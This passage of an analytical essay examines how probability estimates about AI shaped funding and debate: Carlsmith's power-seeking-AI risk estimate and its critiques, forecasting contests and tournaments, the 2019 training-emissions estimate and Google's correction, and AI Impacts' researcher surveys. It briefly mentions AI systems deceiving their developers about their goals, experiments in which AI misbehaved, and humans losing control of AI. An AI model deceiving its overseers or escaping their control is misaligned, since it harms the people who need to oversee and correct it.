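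Carlsmith hedged the result heavily. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He pointed out that most of the people he discussed AI with were worried about it. He also described his total as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He published numbers anyway because he thought words like "significant risk" made it too hard to see where people disagreed. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

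### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the method as well as the numbers. People dislike sounding certain, so they tend to give each premise a moderate probability. He pointed out that if every premise gets about 50 percent, a six-premise argument comes to 1 in 64, or about 1.5 percent, and a three-premise argument to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. He worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent, which lies between the two, mostly reflected this habit.

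Part of the problem is correlation. If two things must both go wrong, each has a probability of 50 percent, and they always go wrong together because both depend on whether governments are competent, then the chance of both is 50 percent. Someone who multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 gets 25 percent. The second factor should be the probability that the second thing goes wrong given that the first has, which here is 100 percent. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities, but Soares doubted that people raise their estimates enough to account for the correlation. Soares's own figures for the six premises come to about 69 percent.

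Soares also showed that the choice of what to multiply can reverse the result. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. An equally cautious person who gives these conditions moderate probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would get a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a 77.5 percent chance of doom.

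Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, should be tiny. He considered at least three claims about AI clearly separate: that it arrives by 2070, that making it safe is hard, and that we fail and lose everything. He also questioned the survival argument, since humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions.

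This seems right about survival, but it doesn't remove the worry about moderate probabilities. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he chose those numbers after getting used to the longer argument and tried to keep them consistent with it. He told Soares he was thinking of raising the fifth premise, since a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might be likely to lose control altogether. Carlsmith later revised his estimate to above 10 percent, in the direction Soares wanted, though he didn't credit Soares in his note.

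Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that superforecasters gave the six premises median probabilities of 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Their medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their overall probability was 1 percent. That gap is consistent with Soares's objection but doesn't prove it, because the medians for different premises can come from different people, and their product needn't match anyone's view.

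Carlsmith changed his mind only a little. He didn't find the forecasters' written arguments convincing, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He considered the sixth premise, to which they gave 40 percent and he gave 95, largely a matter of ethics.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for analysis that shifted three of its probability estimates. The first was a 15 percent chance that, if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because it loses control of AGI. The other two were a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund and announced the prizes, defined AGI roughly as AI that can do any human job for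 $25 an hour or less.

The fund would pay $500,000 for published work that moved its 15 percent estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent, and $1.5 million for work that moved it below 3 percent or above 75 percent. It offered similar prizes for work that changed its estimate of when AGI would arrive. It also offered $200,000 prizes for outstanding reference works or critiques, even if they didn't move an estimate that far, and guaranteed $50,000 to each of the three most useful entries. Because the fund was judging challenges to its own beliefs, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters to be able to award prizes that it had wrongly withheld.

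The first estimate applies only if AGI is developed by 2070. If the chance of that is 40 percent, a value between Beckstead's figures for 2043 and 2100, the overall risk by then is 0.40 × 0.15, or 6 percent. To make Carlsmith's 5 percent comparable with Beckstead's 15 percent, one has to divide it by the 65 percent he gave his first premise, which gives about 8 percent. His original estimate was therefore close to the lower prize threshold, although the two men defined the AI systems differently. Beckstead called Carlsmith's total "perhaps somewhat low" and wrote that he would probably change his mind if someone showed that the premises deserved very different probabilities.

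Beckstead wrote that the fund thought its whole interest in AI might be a "misguided sideshow", and wanted to know soon "because it would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars". Few funders have tied money to a probability so openly. He set the thresholds for the larger prizes at about half and double the current estimate because changes of that size would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. A critic who showed that the estimate should be 12 percent instead of 15 could have won only one of the smaller prizes.

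FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest's December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned, so its commitment was never tested. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The announcement is good evidence that the fund intended to base its spending on its risk estimates, but it doesn't show that a funder with staff, grantees and a reputation in the field would have cut its spending if persuaded that the risk was lower.

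### The 2023 contest and the persuasion tournament

Open Philanthropy adopted the idea with much less money. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in total for essays on two of the same questions, the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. This time, essays did not have to move a probability past a threshold to win.

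*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners from 135 entries. Several of the winners thought the danger was smaller or further away than Open Philanthropy did. One essay that shared first place argued that financial markets aren't pricing in AGI within 30 years. Another winning essay gave a less than 1 percent chance that AI systems would by default deceive their developers about their goals. The judges stressed that they didn't agree with everything they had rewarded.

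Open Philanthropy gave a $75,000 award, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work in December 2022, after the tournament ended.

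The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, explained them to one another and could earn money for persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. When catastrophes short of extinction were included, the medians were 20 and 9 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

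Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some of them blamed the format, in which they debated through written comments with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates and could wait a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the later project in which 22 people discussed AI risk at length also barely brought the two sides' views closer.

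About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher estimates partly reflect who agreed to take part. Earlier headline estimates may also have affected the answers. The question documents mentioned Ord's and Carlsmith's figures, and one participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22 percent, suspected that others had treated 10 percent as the most extreme opinion a sensible person could hold.

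By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6 percent.

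This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters on how fast AI improves. It is less relevant to extinction, because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him mainly about what happens once powerful AI exists. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to hydrogen prices, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no detectable relation to their estimates of existential risk.

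### Did the money follow the numbers?

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, four years before Ord's book and five before Carlsmith's report, which suggests that the extinction estimates justified an existing choice more than they caused it. In a 2024 reading list, it placed Carlsmith's report among materials that "explain why we have long supported work to reduce risks" from AI. It also said there that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree, so it had no official probability on which to base its grants.

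Open Philanthropy's spending on AI did grow enormously. Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the funder's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12 percent of the $2.8 billion it gave away in total. But this eight-year total doesn't show whether grants rose after Carlsmith doubled his estimate, or fell after the superforecasters gave lower ones. Open Philanthropy's main donors would also have been spending more by then whatever anyone thought of AI, because, as its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* explains, they want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes.

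In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), the organisation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, explain what changed. They list rapid progress in AI, wider agreement among experts about the worst risks, experiments in which AI systems misbehaved, and competition between countries. They do not list a revised probability of catastrophe. They do revisit Karnofsky's estimate of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, which felt very bold in 2016 and which they now consider accurate or even conservative. They also cite the award to the Forecasting Research Institute as an example of supporting people who disagree with them, but do not mention cutting any grants because of it.

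Ignoring a change from 5 to 10 percent can be rational. In the example of the donor with $10 million, any probability above 0.25 percent led to the same decision. A funder who reasons this way should mostly ignore ordinary revisions and react only to very large ones. But this also makes the funder hard to prove wrong. If critics can argue a probability down by a factor of ten without changing a single grant, the grants depend mostly on the stakes and the guess about tractability, and critics would do better to challenge those.

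The clearest documented effect of the risk probabilities is that funders paid for more research on such probabilities. The Future Fund started the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's premises, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy then held an essay contest and made grants to the Forecasting Research Institute. These sums are small compared with $336 million, but they made forecasting existential risk a research subject with its own staff and experiments.

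*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time AI safety workers also grew, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Over that period, it estimates, technical researchers increased from 300 to 600 and workers in other areas, such as policy, from 100 to 500. Such counts depend on who is included. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports that 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand people" when it includes researchers at the big companies and in universities. The growth followed Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made AI look important to people who had never seen either estimate.

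The field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 by 2025, which weakens the career advice's argument from neglect, assuming the same probability of catastrophe. However, companies spent more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024, nearly ten times as much as in 2015, and someone who thinks safety research has to keep pace with that spending could reasonably conclude that the field is still far too small.

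## The 2019 carbon estimate and emissions reporting

In June 2019, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum) estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training language models. Its largest estimate, 626,155 pounds, is about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, including fuel. Unlike the 47 percent estimate, which was about other people's jobs, and the extinction estimates, which were about something that may never happen, this one was about AI researchers' own work.

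### How the estimate works

Training a model means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it does its task well, which can take many chips weeks. Strubell and colleagues ran each model for at most a day, repeatedly sampling the hardware's power draw, and took the full training time from the paper that introduced the model. They used these figures to calculate the energy used, then multiplied it by 1.58, because the average data centre used 58 percent extra for things like cooling, and by 0.954, the average pounds of carbon dioxide that US power generation emits per kilowatt-hour.

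The smallest model they tested was the basic version of the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. It took 12 hours to train on eight graphics chips (GPUs), and the hardware drew about 1.416 kilowatts:

1.416 × 12 × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 26 pounds

The 626,155 pounds come from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best ones. Google researchers had used such a search to find an improved design called the Evolved Transformer, and they reported that it took 979 million training steps in total. A large Transformer needs 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours:

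1.515 × 274,120 × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 626,000 pounds

This is about 24,000 times the figure for the small model. Unlike the other estimates, it depends on a guess about how Google ran the search.

The most reliable of the large figures got much less attention. Strubell and colleagues had logs of all 4,789 training jobs behind a language-processing system that Strubell had helped develop over six months. Training the finished system once emitted about 39 pounds, but developing it emitted 78,468 pounds, or 0.6 times a car's lifetime emissions. This figure supports their main point, that trial and error produces far more emissions than the final training run, and it didn't require guessing another team's methods.

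### How a search became "an AI model"

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, describes how the estimate spread. One of the 2019 paper's authors posted a table with the five-car figure on Twitter, many people shared it, and the press picked it up. MIT Technology Review (2019) ran a headline saying that training one AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars do from factory to scrapyard. The article explained that this figure came from the architecture search, and that the highest-emitting model without one, BERT, came to about 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. The headline didn't mention the search, and the figure of 26 pounds for an ordinary small model didn't make headlines. The journalist had some excuse, because the summary table in the 2019 paper lists the search under "Training one model".

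The comparison with cars made an impression on researchers. Futurism quotes Siva Reddy, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who thought many in the field had not understood the scale "until we saw these comparisons".

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020), by the same researchers, halved the assumed emissions per kilowatt-hour because Amazon's cloud service now reported getting half its energy from renewable sources. This lowered the estimate for the search to 313,078 pounds, or two and a half cars. But in December 2020 an AI researcher writing for The Conversation still gave "five cars" as an estimate for training "an AI model".

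### What Google's records showed

The larger correction came from the company that had run the search. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) had access to the company's records, and their team included the researchers who had designed the search. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, they identified two reasons why the estimate was too high.

The first was a misunderstanding. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested candidate designs on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step used a full-size model. The proxy model was smaller, which made each step about 2.3 times cheaper, and it processed an eighth as much data per step, which made it another 8 times cheaper. Together these come to 18.7. Patterson and colleagues set out the original calculation like this:

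8 chips × 979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 hours × 0.2855 pounds per chip-hour ≈ 626,000 pounds

With the proxy it becomes:

1 chip × 979,000,000 steps × 0.00012 hours × 0.2855 pounds per chip-hour ≈ 33,500 pounds

The second reason was that Google had used more efficient hardware. Its own AI chips, called TPUs, did about 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as the GPUs in the estimate, and its data centre had an energy overhead of 10 percent instead of 58 percent. The local electricity was slightly dirtier than the US average, so clean power does not explain any of the reduction. These differences lower the result by another factor of about 5, to 7,096 pounds. In kilograms, the original estimate was 284,019, which is 88 times the actual emissions of 3,223.

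The factor of 18.7 is an error, but whether the factor of 5 is one depends on whether the estimate is meant to cover Google's own emissions or those from an average data centre. Strubell and colleagues had stated that they assumed average American conditions. Running the same search on those GPUs in an average data centre would have emitted about a quarter of a car's lifetime total, while Google emitted about 6 percent of that total.

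Most of the correction's authors worked for Google, which had an interest in a low figure. But they published the calculation in enough detail for others to follow, and they thanked Strubell for suggestions. They also accepted part of the blame, because the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered across several sections of the original Google paper.

Strubell and colleagues had come close to the right answer. Their results table also lists the search as 32,623 hours on a single TPU, almost exactly what Google later confirmed. They left the carbon column blank in that row because there was no public information on how much power a TPU draws. Google later gave the average as 208 watts. With that number, the 2019 formula gives about 10,200 pounds of CO2 equivalent, or about a twelfth of a car's lifetime emissions. Most of the error could have been avoided if the wattage had been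 public in 2019.

### Mistaking the search for the model

Other researchers then made a second mistake by treating the figures for the whole search as the figures for training the one model it found. A search happens once, and anyone can reuse the resulting design. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues count more than 1,000 papers that cite the 2019 study for the carbon impact of AI models. Some of these reported that the Evolved Transformer needed more than two million GPU-hours and millions of dollars to train.

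Patterson (2022) reports in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* that training that model takes 120 hours of TPU time, costs $40 and produces 2.4 kilograms of carbon emissions. The papers' figures were therefore about 120,000 times too high. He compares the mistake to overestimating by a factor of 100 the emissions from building a car, then using that number for the emissions from driving it.

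The factor of 120,000 is somewhat favourable to Google because the 2.4-kilogram figure is for a data centre in Iowa and subtracts the clean energy that Google buys on the local grid. Without that subtraction, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms, and the overstatement is still about 20,000-fold. The 2019 paper contained enough information to avoid this error. Its summary table gives 192 pounds for training a large Transformer once, on the line just above the figure for the search.

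The search also seems to have prevented more emissions than it caused. When Google trained a chatbot called Meena, using the Evolved Transformer instead of the ordinary one saved about 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. The five-car figure did not account for this saving.

Researchers still misread the estimate. *ML-EcoLyzer* (2025), a paper on measuring the environmental cost of AI, attributes the 284,000 kilograms to tuning the model BERT-large. Strubell and colleagues did not measure BERT-large, because it needed more memory than their hardware had.

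### What researchers did about it

In July 2019, a month after the estimate appeared, Roy Schwartz and colleagues published "Green AI", which proposed that researchers treat efficiency as a measure of success alongside accuracy. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, present Green AI as a response to the carbon estimate and describe how it grew into a research field. Schwartz's group may well have been thinking about efficiency already, since a month is a short time to write a paper. But the two papers have stayed linked, and *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research* (2026), which maps the literature on AI's footprint, finds groups of work organised around each of them.

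Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting the arithmetic operations needed to train a model, since energy is harder to measure. Patterson and colleagues objected in 2022 that the number of operations is a poor guide to energy use. Fetching data from memory can take about 6,000 times as much energy as a single operation, and one automated search had found models that ran faster despite doing 2.4 times as many operations.

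Tools for estimating emissions followed quickly. In 2019 Alexandre Lacoste and colleagues released an online calculator that accounts for where the computing happens. Its developers then worked on CodeCarbon, software that monitors energy use during training, and another group wrote a similar tool called CarbonTracker. The calculators are rough but useful. When Patterson and colleagues compared estimates from two of them with their own figures for Google's and OpenAI's models, the estimates ranged from about half to 2.4 times those figures, a much smaller error than a factor of 88.

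The calculator also seems to have changed what Strubell and colleagues asked for. In the 2019 five-car paper, they asked authors to report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings. They did not ask for carbon reporting, the norm people associate with that paper, until 2020, when they recommended Lacoste's calculator for it.

Conferences have done more to welcome research on AI's emissions than to require authors to report them. Two language-processing conferences, EACL and NAACL, had "Efficient and Green" tracks in 2021. Checklists that every author must fill in are a stronger tool, but efforts to add emissions to them are still mostly proposals. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests a list of questions for authors in one subfield, including whether they offset their emissions. *Position* (2026), a paper on open-source AI, recommends that conferences encourage environmental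 reporting in their reproducibility checklists, with higher expectations for work that uses a lot of computing. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (October 2026) still argued that all AI research should report its emissions, which implies that this was not yet normal.

The best-documented effect of the mistaken estimate is Google's reply, which corrected it, provided better data, and led to at least one decision that probably cut emissions. Patterson and colleagues credited Strubell's paper, among others, with making the field aware of the problem. At Strubell's suggestion, they published energy and carbon figures for five large models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. They also asked authors to report energy and emissions themselves, citing the difficulty of reconstructing the search. After reading early drafts, some of their colleagues moved the training of a large language model to a data centre with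 a smaller carbon footprint.

### How many models report emissions

Hugging Face, the most popular website for sharing trained models, gives every model a page called a model card, with an optional field for the carbon emitted in training. For *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) collected data on all 170,464 models on the site up to March 2023. Only 1,417 of them, or 0.8 percent, had emissions data. The monthly share peaked at 3.12 percent in October 2021, when the field was new, and was 0.62 percent in March 2023. The researchers found no statistically significant trend and described reporting as stalled.

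The 0.8 percent figure overstates voluntary reporting, because more than 90 percent of the reports came from AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that fills in the field automatically. Makers entered emissions themselves for at most about 150 models, fewer than one in a thousand. This suggests that default settings in popular tools can increase reporting more than appeals to researchers can.

The share of models with reported emissions is a harsh test, though. Most of these models are tiny. Their median emissions were 4.69 grams, less than charging a phone produces, so it matters little whether the makers of such models report them. The share of total emissions that researchers disclose would be a more useful measure, and a few very large models could dominate that total.

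Newer data show a lower share on Hugging Face. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) found the carbon field on only 2,422 of more than two million model pages, about 0.1 percent. They estimate that training the 5,227 most popular models emitted around 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Outside estimates have become more accurate, though. When Wang and colleagues checked their method against models with published totals, excluding unreliable disclosures and outliers, about three-quarters of their estimates were within a factor of two.

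Luccioni and colleagues examined a database of 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025. No developer of these models directly reported energy use or emissions before 2019. The share of models with such a report then rose to 10 percent in 2022 and fell afterwards. The timing of the rise is consistent with the 2019 paper having an effect, but there is no comparison group, and developers were becoming more open about their models in general during those years. Luccioni and colleagues link the fall to commercial secrecy after ChatGPT's release. In May 2025, models whose developers had disclosed nothing useful for estimating emissions processed 84 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

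### Too high, then too low

By the time most people had heard of the five-car estimate, training some models had already emitted more than that. Training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes for the search. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google's report of about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models and Meta's report of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the old estimate, or about 200 cars. The largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, accounts for 8,930 tonnes, or 31 times the old estimate, which is a fairer comparison because the family total covers several models.

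Strubell and colleagues were still wrong about the particular search they were estimating. But someone who took "five cars" as a warning about where the field was heading would have been closer to the truth than someone who took the correction as a reason to relax. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone adopted the best methods. Morand and colleagues find that the energy use and carbon footprint of training notable models grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025. Chips became far more efficient, but developers mostly used the gains to train larger models. The decade isn't over, and the prediction was conditional, but so far it looks too optimistic.

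Training the Llama 3 family emitted about a million times as much carbon as training the small Transformer in the 2019 estimate, so no single figure could have described "an AI model" for long. The five-car figure also kept attention on training, although running models for users accounted for about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Hugging Face's carbon field likewise covers only training.

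It is harder to say whether the reporting habit needed an exaggerated number. The 78,468 pounds from Strubell's own logs would have supported the same recommendations, and Google's correction would not have affected it. But a figure equal to the lifetime emissions of about 0.6 cars might have attracted far less attention, and Google might then never have published its own data. The exaggeration probably helped start emissions reporting but didn't make it routine, and some companies with the most widely used models are among those that disclose the least.

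## Surveys asking AI researchers about extinction, 2016 to 2026

Nobody has records that could correct an estimate of human extinction, as Google had for the computing behind the five-car estimate. The nearest substitute is to ask many people who know the technology, which AI Impacts has done since 2016. Its surveys are the source of two of the most repeated claims about AI: that researchers see a 5 percent chance of it wiping out humanity, and that half of them put the chance at 10 percent or more.

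### What AI Impacts asked

In 2016 AI Impacts and several academics contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people, a random half of those who had published at the same conferences in 2021, and 738 (17 percent) replied.

The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, and offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that paying people raised the response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its replies to critics.

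All three earlier surveys included a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that it would exist at some point and divided 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in each survey.

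By 2022 AI Impacts thought "extremely bad" was too vague, so it added questions asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version gave the cause as "future AI advances" and another as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 a third version asked about AI advances "within the next 100 years". Each respondent got only one version, chosen at random. These are the 2023 results:

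| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median answer was 5 percent for extinction from AI in general and 10 percent for extinction from losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The second median was still higher because different people answered the two questions, and they mostly chose round numbers like 5 and 10. When about half of the answers are 10 or higher, a small change in that share can move the median from 5 to 10. The share was 47 percent for the general question and 51 percent for the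 question about losing control.

### How 48 percent became "half of AI researchers"

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the best-known result, that 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, immediately added that another 25 percent put it at zero.

The 48 percent figure was repeated much more widely than the 25 percent figure. In March 2023 the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology campaigners, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They wrote that over 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence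 companies" had taken a survey, and that half had given at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment.

The essay seems to mix up two survey questions. The 48 percent comes from the long-run question, which 559 people answered and which doesn't mention disempowerment. The essay's wording is closer to the question about losing control. That question was answered by 162 people, not 700, and the median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them, or 81 people, gave 10 percent or more.

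The Manila Bulletin column *The dark side of AI* (2023) supports this reading. It credits Harris and Raskin with the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction "due to our inability to control AI". It also describes these researchers as people the two men "spoke to", although the survey was an anonymous online poll. Raskin also used the other question in a television interview summarised in *Video Link*, saying that nearly half of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. He described the 48 percent accurately but left out who had replied.

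The airplane comparison drew immediate objections. Giansiracusa (2023) called it "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the AI estimates are made-up numbers. He is right about where the numbers come from, but a passenger who heard that half the engineers merely had a bad feeling about the plane would probably still get off.

The comparison has other problems. Its engineers built the plane and are talking about a specific flight, whereas the survey respondents were guessing, with no time frame, about machines that didn't exist yet. Five out of six of the researchers invited to the survey never answered. Respondents also thought AI might do a great deal of good, giving a median probability of 10 percent to an "extremely good" outcome, while the essay's passengers gain only a trip.

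The 2023 results also changed in retelling. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that nearly 58 percent of researchers agreed AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences". That 58 percent had given an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent. Anyone who answered 1 percent also thought it could happen, so the share who believed it possible must have been higher.

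The share of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent. The more alarming 2022 figure stayed in use. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page that also quotes scientists from 2024, attributes the 48 percent to "738 attendees" of the two conferences. The 738 were conference authors, and 559 of them answered the question.

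### Who takes part

People who fear AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, which would skew the results. AI Impacts correctly replies that its response rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, and the expected rate was about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But this does little to address the concern, because a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be badly skewed.

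Its other evidence is better. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. If the questions about extinction put sceptics off, more of them should have quit when they reached those questions.

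That defence is weaker for the 2022 survey, the source of the famous 48 percent figure, because only 536 of its 738 respondents (73 percent) finished.

AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to respond. If the pattern was similar in 2022, that year's survey, which Harari and colleagues presented as the opinion of the people behind the leading companies, probably included too few company researchers.

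Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys probably attract junior people with less email to deal with. The citation data support her guess, though AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to people's estimates. She also noted that AI Impacts doesn't recruit from the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Checking who responded can't settle whether this omission skews the results, because people who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

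The best argument against a large bias comes from the answers of respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm.

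This doesn't rule out the possibility that sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. About 15 percent of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and some of them may have felt as he did. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Only a dozen replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, including long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems.

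It's possible to work out roughly how much a bias would matter. Suppose the 85 percent who didn't respond in 2023 were only half as likely as the respondents to give an extremely bad outcome 10 percent or more. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 19 ≈ 22 percent

That's far from half of AI researchers, but it is still more than one in five.

### How few answered the extinction questions

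The 48 percent in the 2022 survey came from the long-run question, which 559 people answered. Critics noticed that only 149 people had answered a separate question, about extinction from AI advances in general, and some concluded that the 48 percent came from that question.

AI Impacts showed most questions to only some of the respondents, so that it could ask about more things without making the survey too long. The people who didn't answer a question had therefore not all refused to. Because AI Impacts chose who saw each question at random, a small group's answers should be much the same as a large group's, only less precise. With 149 answers, a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 559 answers and 2 for 2,704.

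The 2023 survey mostly answers this objection. More than 2,600 people, about 95 percent of respondents, answered one of the three extinction questions, and the medians for the two questions repeated from 2022 didn't change. However, margins of error account only for the random assignment of questions, not for bias in who responds.

### Leading questions

Dietterich told Scientific American that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers believe. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being given any mechanism for it.

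Dietterich's objection applies to the long-run question, which assumes that such machines will exist. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster if they exist, and a 50 percent chance that they ever will, sees a risk of only 5 percent from them. But the extinction questions don't include that assumption, and in 2023 respondents were more likely to give 10 percent or more on those than on the long-run question. If the assumption were inflating the answers, one would expect more such answers on the long-run question.

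Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and that its differently worded questions got similar results. But none of those questions described a mechanism for extinction, so the similar results don't show how people would answer if they first had to think one through.

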